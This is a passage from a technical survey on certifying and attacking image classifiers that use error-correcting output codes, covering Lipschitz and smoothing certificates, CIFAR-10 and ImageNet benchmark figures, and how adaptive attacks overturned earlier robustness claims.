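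| Bits | t | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 1.49σ | 1.57σ | 1.28σ |
| 32 | 7 | 2.27σ | 1.64σ | 1.28σ |
| 64 | 15 | 3.32σ | 1.64σ | 1.28σ |

The 1.49σ radius for 16 bits with independent errors excludes the four-bit error patterns that the decoder also corrects. Including them raises the share of correctly decoded copies from 93.2% to 96.6% and the radius to 1.83σ.

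In the fourth column, every bit is wrong on 5% of the noisy copies, and the other errors are independent. The shared errors hardly matter for 16 bits, but they limit longer codes to 1.64σ because no code can correct a copy on which every bit is wrong.

The builder doesn't have to know which column applies, because the sampling measures how often the decoded class is right with whatever correlation the bits have. The certificate shrinks if correlation makes that rate lower. Estimating the rate from samples also reduces the radius slightly. The 64-bit code with independent errors would fail on about 45 of 100,000 copies, and the usual confidence bound would reduce its radius from 3.32σ to 3.2σ.

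However, the radius depends only on how often the final class is right under noise. An ordinary ten-class network that is right on 93.2% of the noisy copies gets the same radius of 1.49σ. Smoothing replaces the problem of resisting an attacker with that of resisting random noise, where a large minimum distance can help. The extra bits are worthwhile only if the code improves accuracy on noisy images.

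### A gap between classes from the code distance

One theorem does get from minimum distance to a distance in input space without any Lipschitz constant. Balcan, Dick and Mansour (2015), in *Label Efficient Learning by Exploiting Multi-class Output Codes*, consider inputs with n numbers and make three assumptions:

- each bit classifier is linear, and on any point that belongs to a class, at most β bits differ from that class's codeword;
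- the minimum distance of the code is at least 2β + n + 1;
- at most n of the decision boundaries pass through any single point.

Then there is a gap g > 0 such that points of different classes are always more than g apart.

The proof starts with two points from different classes. Their codewords differ in at least 2β + n + 1 positions, and at most β bits are wrong at each point, so the two output strings differ in at least n + 1 positions. The straight line between the points therefore crosses at least n + 1 boundaries. At most n boundaries meet at any one point, so the crossings cannot all be in the same place, and the two points must be a positive distance apart. Applying this to the closest pair of points from each pair of classes gives the gap.

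The second condition is impractical for images. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 numbers, so the code would need a minimum distance of 3,073 even if every bit classifier were perfect. By the Plotkin bound, a ten-class code with that distance has at least 5,532 bits, and each bit would have to be a linear function of the pixels. The condition is easier to meet if the bits are linear functions of a few learned features. With seven features and no bit errors, a minimum distance of 8 is enough. But the gap is then a distance between feature vectors, and converting it to a distance between images still requires a Lipschitz constant.

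The theorem also gives no value for g, which can be tiny. In the earlier repetition code, all fifteen thresholds were at 0.50, which violates the third condition. Spacing them one billionth apart satisfies all three conditions, but the guaranteed gap is then only about 14 billionths.

Even a large gap would not certify a classifier, because the first condition limits bit errors only on points that belong to a class, and an image altered by an attacker may not be one of them. Balcan and colleagues instead infer the structure of the data from the code's success. If a linear output code with a large distance works, the classes must form separate clusters, and a learner can label each cluster by asking for the label of one point in it.

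## Certifying networks that decode by correlation

Counting flipped bits is enough to certify a network only if it uses hard decoding. Most coded neural networks use soft decoding, which can fail when one bit is wrong or succeed when several are. A certificate for soft decoding has to bound how far the whole vector of scores can move.

### The soft-decoding certificate

Let g(x) denote the vector of N scores, c_y the codeword of the predicted class y, and c_j a rival codeword at Hamming distance d_j from c_y. The rival ties with c_y when the lead, g(x)·(c_y − c_j), falls to zero.

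The two codewords lie 2√d_j apart. As shown earlier, if L is a Lipschitz constant of g, the rival cannot catch up while

**‖δ‖₂ < g(x)·(c_y − c_j) / (2√d_j · L),**

and the smallest of these values over all rivals is a certified radius.

Bits on which the codewords agree contribute nothing to the lead. Let c_i be the i-th entry of c_y, and let A be the average of c_i z_i over the d_j bits that differ. The lead is then 2d_j A, and the radius against class j is √d_j · A/L. When z equals c_y, A = 1 and the radius is √d_j/L.

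In the running example, suppose every score has size 0.9. If all eight differing bits are right, the radius is 2.55/L. If one is wrong, A falls to 0.675 and the radius to 1.91/L.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the same bound for ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Their bound divides the gap between two class scores by K‖w_y − w_j‖₂, where w_y and w_j are rows of the last weight matrix and K is a Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. A soft-decoded network is an ordinary network whose last weight matrix has the codewords as its rows, so ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ = 2√d_j. For a one-hot code, the radius reduces to the usual Lipschitz margin certificate, gap/(√2·L).

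The boundary distance lead/(2√d_j) is exact in the space of scores, and rougher measures can fail to certify most of it. *HiER-BLS* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses this distance for coded classifiers whose stored weights contain errors. An earlier rule took half the distance between codewords and subtracted the distance from the output to its own codeword. If the output in the running example is exactly twice the right codeword, the nearest boundary is 5.66 away, but the earlier rule gives 2.83 − 4, which is negative and so certifies nothing.

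The factor 2√d_j·L can also be too large, because g may be most sensitive in a direction that has no effect on the comparison. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, divide each lead by a Lipschitz constant of that lead alone. If the scores come from a linear layer with weight matrix W, and the layers before it have Lipschitz constant K, the lead has Lipschitz constant K‖Wᵀ(c_y − c_j)‖₂. Ten classes need 45 such constants, which the builder computes once.

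Most of the slack usually comes from the bound on the network. In an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues' upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. The steepest gradient near a given image was only about 12% smaller than the steepest they found anywhere.

Without such a bound, a large lead does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the lead of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within an L_2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

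A network has to be trained for certification if its certificates are to be useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class during training, so the correct class has to outscore the others by the margin that certification at ε requires. In a coded network, the corresponding method adds 2√d_j·L·ε to the correlation of each wrong class j.

### How the distance cancels

For a fixed L, the radius √d/L is larger for codes with a larger distance, and the running example has twice the radius of a one-hot code. But L describes all the outputs together, so it can grow as the builder adds outputs.

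Suppose each bit has its own Lipschitz constant L_0. Only the d differing bits affect the comparison. As the squares of the bits' constants add up, together they have a constant of at most L_0√d. The guaranteed radius at a codeword is then

√d / (L_0√d) = 1/L_0,

whatever d is.

The same result follows from the average A. Each of the d correct-signed scores can fall by at most L_0‖δ‖₂, so their average can't fall by more than that. The soft-decoding radius is therefore the average of the radii of the differing bits, with wrong bits counted as negative, whereas hard decoding uses their median. A longer code raises this average only if the new bits have larger radii, on average, than the old ones.

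The constant L_0√d is a worst case, reached when the gradients are aligned. Suppose the scores are linear and their gradients, each multiplied by its correct sign, have length L_0 and pairwise cosine similarity ρ. The radius at a codeword is then √(d/(1 + (d − 1)ρ))/L_0. With d = 8 and L_0 = 1, this is 2.83 for orthogonal gradients, 1.33 for ρ = 0.5 and 1 for aligned gradients.

The builder can instead force the whole output to keep a fixed L while d grows. The data then limit the radius, because the network can output exact codewords for two images of different classes only if the images are at least 2√d/L apart. With L = 1, this separation is 2.83 for the one-hot code and 5.66 for the running example.

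If two images are 2 apart and L = 1, neither network can reach its targets on both images. The one-hot network can output at most 0.71 times the right codeword on each image, and the running example at most 0.35 times. At these maximum outputs, both networks have a radius of 1, half the distance between the images.

| | One-hot, d = 2 | Running example, d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius at a codeword, L = 1 for the whole output | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
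| Distance between classes that this requires | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Radius for two images 2 apart, L = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius at a codeword, L_0 = 1 for each bit | 1 | 1 |

Even where the classes are 5.66 apart, the one-hot network has a smaller radius because of the size of its targets. If the targets were ±2 instead of ±1, with the same L, its radius would also be 2.83. At fixed L, raising the Hamming distance from 2 to 8 increases the radius as much as doubling the one-hot targets.

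### A Hadamard layer is a scaled rotation

For Hadamard codes a stronger statement holds. The soft-decoding certificate is the ordinary one-hot certificate in different coordinates.

Let C be the matrix whose M rows are the codewords. The rows are orthogonal and have length √N, so CCᵀ = N·I, and the matrix Q = C/√N has orthonormal rows. Multiplying by Qᵀ preserves a vector's length, and multiplying by Q never increases it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* proves both properties.

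Now take any coded network g and define v(x) = Q·g(x), which has one score per class.

1. The score v_k equals g(x)·c_k/√N, so the class with the largest v_k is the class that soft decoding picks.
2. Because Q never increases a length, v has a Lipschitz constant L_v ≤ L.
3. The lead of y over j is √N·(v_y − v_j). In a Hadamard code d = N/2, so 2√d = √(2N).
4. The soft-decoding radius is therefore √N·(v_y − v_j)/(√(2N)·L) = (v_y − v_j)/(√2·L).

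This is the one-hot certificate of v, except that it uses L where the one-hot certificate can use the smaller L_v. The certificate computed from g can therefore equal the one computed from v but never exceed it.

The linear layer described earlier converts in the other direction, turning any one-hot network into a coded one. Its stretching factor of √N cancels in the certificate. For example, with N = 16, a gap of 0.5 between two class scores and a constant of 1, the one-hot radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354. The coded network has a lead of 16 · 0.5 = 8 and a constant of 4, so its radius is also 8/(2√8 · 4) = 0.354.

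When N = M, Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The running example has ten codewords in sixteen dimensions, and Q discards the six dimensions that no codeword uses. Movement in those six dimensions can raise L but cannot change the prediction, so a builder should compute the certificate from v. The argument still holds if the constant column is deleted, because the shortened code behaves like the full one with that output fixed at zero.

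Training could still make a coded network different from a one-hot network, but Zhang and colleagues show that it makes no difference in one simple case. If the features are fixed and ridge regression fits the output weights, training on codewords gives exactly the one-hot weights multiplied by the code table. Every prediction is then the same if the code is orthogonal. Otherwise, correlations between codewords mix the classes' scores, which can change their ranking.

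Deep networks learn their features, so training on codewords may produce better features. But the improvement would appear in v, as larger gaps or a smaller L_v. A fair test of the code compares the certificates of v with those of a network trained on one-hot targets with the same data, architecture and amount of training.

### What tanh outputs change

Verma and Swami apply tanh to each score before correlating. The decoder is still linear in the tanh outputs, so the rotation argument holds with g(x) defined as the vector of those outputs. The equivalent one-hot network has a tanh before its last layer.

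With tanh, a single bit can contribute at most 1 to a correlation. Suppose seven of the eight differing bits are right and one is wrong, all with scores of size 3 and L_0 = 1. Without tanh, the average gives a radius of (21 − 3)/8 = 2.25.

With tanh, a careful calculation gives more. Since tanh is an increasing function, each correct-signed output stays above tanh(c_i z_i − L_0‖δ‖₂). The rival therefore cannot catch up while

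Σ tanh(c_i z_i − L_0‖δ‖₂) > 0, with the sum over the differing bits.

In the example this holds up to a radius of 2.86. Taking the average after tanh and dividing by L_0 instead gives only 0.75. That figure is sound, but it is based on the assumption that tanh has its steepest slope everywhere.

Multiplying the scores by a large factor before tanh pushes the outputs towards ±1, so the decoder approaches hard decoding. The radius then moves from the average of the bit radii towards their median, which is 3 in this example. Neither limit depends on d. If all the differing bits have a score of 3, the radius is 3 whether two bits differ or eight.

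The flat parts of tanh also make gradients a poor guide to the radius. At a score of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so the gradient after tanh is about a hundred times smaller than the gradient before it. But tanh does not change the distance at which the score changes sign.

### Why L_∞ is harder

The d cancels in every norm. If L_0 bounds how fast each score can change per unit of L_∞ perturbation, the average of d scores cannot change faster, and the radius at a codeword is again 1/L_0. The harder problem is to keep L_0 small in L_∞ without losing the ability to classify.

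*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* traces the difficulty to simple logical functions. For example, suppose an image has n pixels, each 0 or 1, and its label is + if at least one pixel is on. Any two different images are 1 apart in L_∞, so a radius of ½ is possible for every image. A classifier that outputs + when the brightest pixel is above ½ achieves this radius, because changing each pixel by at most ε changes the brightest value by at most ε.

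A standard Lipschitz network cannot certify a radius close to this. Such a network alternates linear layers with functions that act on one unit at a time, and each layer usually has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In L_∞, the absolute weights entering a unit can therefore add up to at most 1. With a single layer, at least one of the n pixels then has an absolute weight of at most 1/n. Turning on that pixel alone changes the score by at most 1/n, so the black image and the image with only that pixel on cannot both have a certified radius above 1/(2n).

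The paper proves that extra depth does not help, whatever the activation function. For n = 3,072 the limit is 0.00016, or about 0.04/255. Correlating with codewords does not avoid this limit, because averaging the differing bits only adds another linear layer whose weights sum to 1. The theorem covers an artificial task and does not set the limit for photographs, but a network that cannot represent "any of these features is present" is still at a disadvantage on them.

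L_2 networks can avoid losing signal more easily, because an orthogonal weight matrix can mix its inputs while preserving all L_2 distances. However, a square matrix that preserves all L_∞ distances can only reorder its inputs and change their signs.

The paper's SortNet removes this obstacle by sorting the inputs to each unit before weighting them, which lets the unit compute a maximum. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 56.9% at an L_∞ radius of 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255.

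### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for L_2 certification. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved the best recent results for Lipschitz networks, with models of up to two billion parameters. Their method keeps each weight matrix orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. The resulting network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and can certify a prediction in a single forward pass.

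For smoothing, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a method by Carlini and colleagues that uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of the input before classifying it. The table gives the method's result at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

| Dataset | L_2 radius | LipNeXt | Smoothing with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 81.7% | – |
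| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 52.4% |

The two LipNeXt figures for ImageNet come from separate networks, each trained for its radius. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. It also certifies more CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42, because the 57.0% it certifies at radius 0.5 are certified at every smaller radius too.

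However, the guarantee from smoothing is probabilistic and takes much longer to compute. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies took 14 seconds on one graphics card. LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic in exact arithmetic, but Brau and colleagues point out that its low-precision training makes the constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

A smoothed classifier also needs a set noise level. On CIFAR-10, the level that gives 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 1. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed network to set the noise for each image, which gave 45.3% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% at radius 1 on ImageNet. Both results are lower than those of the best fixed level at each radius, but one system covers the whole range.

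Dividing an L_2 radius by √n converts it to an L_∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, an L_2 radius of 0.5 covers an L_∞ radius of 2.3/255, so smoothing certifies at least 57.0% at 2/255, about the same as SortNet. An L_∞ radius of 8/255 requires an L_2 radius of 1.74. At an L_2 radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' system certifies 8.8%, far below SortNet's 40.4%.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) improves on the CIFAR-10 entries of a 2023 benchmark at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On ImageNet, its method trails only those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than they do. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. In a controlled comparison with an earlier distillation method, its certified accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher,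 but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

LipNeXt, SortNet and the smoothed classifiers in the table each give every class its own score and do not use an output code. By the rotation argument, adding a Hadamard layer to the finished LipNeXt network would leave all of its L_2 certificates unchanged.

LipNeXt's gains in certified accuracy came from more training data and more parameters. With 256 million parameters, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 was 73.2% when Hu and colleagues trained it on the original images and 79.2% when they added images generated by a diffusion model. Doubling the number of parameters raised it to 81.7%.

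## Testing output-coded networks by attack

Nearly all the published robustness figures for output-coded networks come from attacks. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could lower any of these figures. The best-known figure fell from 57% to under 5% within a year.

### The 57% result

Verma and Swami attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at an L_∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255:

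| Network | Code | d | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one network, softmax | one-hot | 2 | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| one network, tanh | 16-bit Hadamard | 8 | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| two networks | one-hot | 2 | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| four networks, tanh | 16-bit Hadamard | 8 | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| four networks, tanh | 32-bit Hadamard | 16 | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| four networks, tanh | 64-bit Hadamard | 32 | 89.6% | 60.1% |
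| one network, adversarial training | one-hot | 2 | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The 32-bit system scored ten points higher than the adversarially trained network, with 2.6 million parameters instead of 45.9 million and no adversarial examples in its training. Random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, three times the attack budget, lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 points.

Even in these figures, minimum distance alone gave little robustness. The 16-bit code had d = 8 in both versions, but its accuracy under attack was 9.9% with one network and 51.5% with the bits split across four. Verma and Swami attributed the difference to lower correlation between the bits.

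They also tried to rule out gradient masking, a defect that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. They plotted accuracy against the budget ε and cited the fall in accuracy towards zero as evidence that the robustness was real.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Only the MNIST curve extends that far. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is correct for about a tenth of the digits. True accuracy under attack therefore cannot be much above 10%, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the images.

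### How the decoder hid the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the source code. The system squashed each score into a fixed range, turned the correlations with the codewords into class probabilities, took their logarithms and applied softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm.

Two of these steps cancel mathematically, since softmax applied to the logarithms of probabilities returns the same probabilities. In floating-point arithmetic they can cause numerical problems, because a rival class whose correlation is not positive gets a probability of zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The squashing function can also remove the gradient. For scores above about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0. PGD in L_∞ can work with tiny gradients because it uses only the sign of each entry, but a zero entry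 gives it no direction.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which measures the true class's lead over its best rival. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. They then made three routine improvements:

- they ran a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong classes;
- they repeated each one from five random starting points;
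- they counted a success at any of the 100 steps, even if the last step had lost it again.

Accuracy fell below 5%.

A later network supports the diagnosis. Philippon and Gagné trained a similar 16-bit system with four groups of four bits and a simpler decoder. Plain PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 8.4%, whereas Verma and Swami had reported 51.5% for theirs. The two systems differ in other ways, but most of Verma and Swami's 51.5% probably came from their decoder's arithmetic.

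An attack can also work without the defended network's gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained a substitute network on labels the defended system gave to training images, then attacked the defended system with adversarial examples made for the substitute. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the output-coded defence did worse than an undefended network at every share except 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it did 6.8 points better on average.

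### Forcing a chosen class

All these attacks succeeded if they produced any wrong class. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) tried the harder task of forcing one particular wrong class, chosen at random for each of 300 images. The network they attacked had a separate branch for each bit, but all branches shared the first six layers.

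Their attack works on the raw scores. Each step pushes the bit that disagrees most with the target class's codeword, while a second term keeps the perturbation small. They compared it with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for the smallest successful perturbation, adapted to push correlations instead of single bits. The figures in brackets are the typical change per pixel value (the root mean square) as a share of the full range, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they reported.

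| Images | Bits | Bit-level attack, coded network | Carlini–Wagner, coded network | Carlini–Wagner, one-hot network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 98.6% (1.2%) | 92.6% (1.4%) | 100% (1.0%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32 | 93.3% (1.1%) | 42.3% (1.1%) | 81.5% (0.7%) |
| MNIST | 16 | 72.3% (7.6%) | 57.6% (9.6%) | 78.0% (5.4%) |

In the traffic-sign row, the coded network resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack on 58% of the images but the bit-level attack on only 7%. A defender who had tried only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

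The 28% of MNIST images on which the bit-level attack failed aren't robust either. These attacks had no perturbation budget, so a successful perturbation always existed, if only replacing the picture with one of the target class. Both these failures and the 22% for the one-hot network reflect the limits of the search.

The code compares better on the size of the change needed to fool the network. That change was about 20% larger for the coded network than for the one-hot network on CIFAR-10, 40% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on the traffic signs. These ratios are rough, because they compare different attacks and different sets of successes. Still, they are well below the factors that the logit-space argument would predict with equal Jacobians, which are 2 for the 16-bit code and 2.8 for the 32-bit code.

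Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim that coded networks give adversarial examples low probabilities, which would make them easy to detect. When the attack stopped at its first success, the average probability of the false class on CIFAR-10 was 0.55. When they required a clear margin on every bit, the average rose to 0.99, higher than the 0.91 that clean images got for their true class. This stricter attack used perturbations about 40% larger and succeeded 82.7% of the time instead of 88.0%.

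### Sixteen separate networks

Philippon and Gagné make the best case for output codes as a defence. They suspected that earlier systems failed because their bit classifiers shared layers, so they trained a complete network for each bit. Their 16-bit code was random but had the same d = 8 and t = 3 as the running example. They applied tanh to the outputs, then decoded by correlation.

For each network, the table gives the accuracy under the strongest of their L_∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 0.031:

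| Bits | t | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | Fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 15 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

With sixteen bits, full separation raised accuracy under attack from 1.4% to 26.4%. An ensemble of sixteen ordinary ten-class networks of about the same size fell to 0.0%, so the number of networks does not explain the gain. The coded system was less accurate on clean images, at 85.8% against 90.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.06, the separate 16-bit system had a smaller advantage over the ordinary ensemble, at 29.0% against 10.5%.

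Longer codes did not help the separate networks, although t rose from 3 to 15. The L_∞ differences are small, given that a figure near 26% has a margin of error of about two points on 2,000 test images. Under L_2 attacks with a budget of 1.0, the figure clearly declined, from 27.0% with 16 bits to 20.9% with 32 and 16.3% with 64.

Philippon and Gagné blame the columns of their code tables. Any two columns are guaranteed to differ on at least three of the ten classes in the 16-bit table but on only one in the 64-bit table, so some pairs of bit classifiers in the longer code may have almost the same task. The experiment changed code length and column separation together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

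The comparison of attacks is as useful as the final figures. "Any step" means that an attack counts as successful if it succeeds at any step. The raw-score version removes tanh from the coded systems and softmax from the ordinary ensemble.

| PGD version | 16 ordinary networks | 16 bits, separate | 64 bits, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy, final step | 0.4% | 41.1% | 34.1% |
| cross-entropy, any step | 0.4% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
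| cross-entropy on raw scores, any step | 61.3% | 27.7% | 45.4% |
| margin loss, final step | 0.4% | 41.8% | 12.0% |
| margin loss, any step | 0.4% | 26.6% | 5.6% |

For the separate 16-bit system, most of the improvement came from counting adversarial examples found at any step, not just the last. On about 15% of the images, PGD found an adversarial example and then moved off it before the last step. For the 64-bit system, the loss mattered more. A likely reason is that cross-entropy gives poor directions when probabilities are extreme. A network that outputs an exact codeword has a lead of 2d = 64 over its nearest rival, which softmax turns into a rival probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

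The choice of loss also changes the apparent effect of code length. Under plain PGD with cross-entropy, the systems with groups of four seem to gain from longer codes, scoring 8.4%, 25.5% and 34.1% with 16, 32 and 64 bits. Verma and Swami's figures rose with length too. Under the strongest attacks, the gain shrinks to about four points.

No version of the attack works best against every system. Removing the squashing function helped against Verma and Swami's decoder, but with a cross-entropy loss it raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 61.3%. Using that attack alone would have made the ensemble look robust when it was not.

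The 26.4% figure has not undergone a test as hard as the one that refuted the 57.4% figure. Philippon and Gagné ran PGD for 200 steps, but they did not attack each wrong class separately and report no random restarts. They also report results separately for each attack. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack could lower the figure but not raise it. In their tests, accuracy fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.08, which makes severe gradient masking less likely but does not rule out a weaker form at 0.031.

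### How many bits the attacks flipped

Philippon and Gagné also plotted the number of wrong bits for each attacked image. With sixteen bits, t = 3, so correction is no longer guaranteed once four bits are wrong.

In the systems whose bits share layers, the counts peak at the minimum distance, which is eight for the 16-bit code. At eight wrong bits, the output can match another class's codeword exactly. When it does, the attack has flipped every bit that separates the two classes, and error correction has no effect. The copied classifier described earlier fails in the same way.

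The fully separate 16-bit system has a much flatter distribution, with a small peak around four and none at eight. The attacker has to change bits one at a time, and many attacks change just enough of them to put another class ahead. The separate 32-bit and 64-bit systems fall between these two patterns. The histograms are the most direct evidence that a code can provide some protection against an attacker, and that it does so only when the bits fail separately.

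The number of wrong bits an attack produces is a lower bound on the flip count B(x, ε). If one perturbation makes five bits wrong, B is at least 5. If the attack makes only two bits wrong, a better attack might make six wrong, particularly because PGD searches for a change of class and doesn't need to flip extra bits once it has found one.

### Adversarial training for each bit

Philippon and Gagné then added adversarial training to the separate 16-bit system, giving each bit classifier its own perturbations. The usual method trains every bit classifier on one perturbation created against the whole system. That perturbation needs to fool only about four of the classifiers, so the other twelve train on an image that wasn't designed to fool them.

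| Perturbation aimed at | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| each bit | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| each bit | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| whole system | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| whole system | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| whole system | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

With two steps, per-bit training raised accuracy under attack from 26.4% to 41.6% but lowered clean accuracy by five points. Its advantage over whole-system training fits the earlier analysis of separate certificates, where the class radius depends on the radii of the individual bits.

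The experiment does not show what the code adds, since it does not include a one-hot network with the same design and adversarial training. That comparison matters because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### A code learned from data

In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) let the network learn its own code table. They first train it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, with a penalty for correlated columns, and then use the average output for each class as that class's codeword. These codewords are lists of real numbers, so the unique-decoding radius does not apply. The decoder picks the codeword whose direction is closest to that of the output.

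Of their three versions, the first builds the table once, the second keeps updating it while the network trains, and the third trains a new network on the second's finished table. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Clean | One gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.27% | 4.63% | 0% |
| contrastive pretraining, no code | 90.07% | 19.96% | 0.06% |
| table built once | 90.10% | 39.81% | 2.40% |
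| table updated during training | 90.28% | 40.77% | 3.21% |
| finished table, new network | 84.28% | 21.94% | 14.51% |

Chou and Chen had full access to the networks they attacked, but their attacks were not adaptive, because they used two standard methods and did not design a loss for their decoder. They do not state the budget or the number of steps, so nobody can compare the 14.51% with other results. They say in their introduction that the learned tables outperform hand-designed and random ones, but their experiments include neither kind.

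Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence with a very similar decoder, which gives each class a fixed target vector and picks the class whose vector is nearest to the network's output. Their adaptive attack moved the output directly towards each wrong class's vector in turn, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031. The same attack is an obvious one to try on a learned code, where it would push the output towards each wrong codeword.

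Even without it, the first two learned tables lose almost all their accuracy under PGD. The third does better, but on traffic signs its accuracy is still only 12.96% under PGD, and its clean accuracy is 57.85%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

### Against adversarial training without a code

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers do not use output codes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In an April 2026 copy, the leader at an L_∞ budget of 8/255 has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. This network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was adversarially trained on 500 million samples, many of them synthetic. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculates that the leaderboard's 98 robust models for this budget average 53.44% under attack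 and 87.49% on clean images.

The best figures for the separately trained 16-bit system, 41.6% and 44.2%, are below that average, even though they come from an easier test. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy at 8/255 was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

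Size and data account for some of the difference. Philippon and Gagné used small networks with eleven convolutional layers and trained them without extra images, while the leader is a very large network. No published result shows that a code would help a system of that scale, but their results do not rule this out.

SortNet, a certified network with no output code, has a proved accuracy of at least 40.4% at 8/255. This is well above the 26.4% upper bound for the separate 16-bit system without adversarial training, and just below the 41.6% upper bound with it.

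### A checklist for robustness claims

Five checks would have exposed most of the inflated figures above.

1. Attack the decoder's real inputs. The loss should use the raw scores z_i, for example the lead z·(c_y − c_j) over a chosen rival j. This is essential with hard decoding, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Each altered image must then go through the complete deployed system, since a decoder without tanh or rounding can give a different class.

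2. Use several losses, every wrong class as a target, and several random starts. Count a success at any step, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Include at least one attack that needs no gradients. AutoAttack is a good start, but it does not adapt to the defence. On RobustBench, a method called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that replaces its unusual layers with smoother ones when computing gradients.

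3. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. With ten equally common classes and pixel values from 0 to 1, it cannot truly exceed about 10% at an L_∞ budget of 0.5, and at a budget of 1 the attacker can substitute any image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network still had 16% accuracy at the full budget, because the cross-entropy loss masked its gradients. Accuracy must also never rise with the budget, as it appeared to do for ECNN. A curve that passes this check can still be too high at small budgets.

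4. Count the flipped bits. Besides the attacks on the class, run one that tries to make as many bits wrong as possible, by reducing the sum of c_i z_i over the bits that are still right. Plot the counts with a line at t + 1. A peak at the minimum distance d means that the bits fall together and the code corrects nothing.

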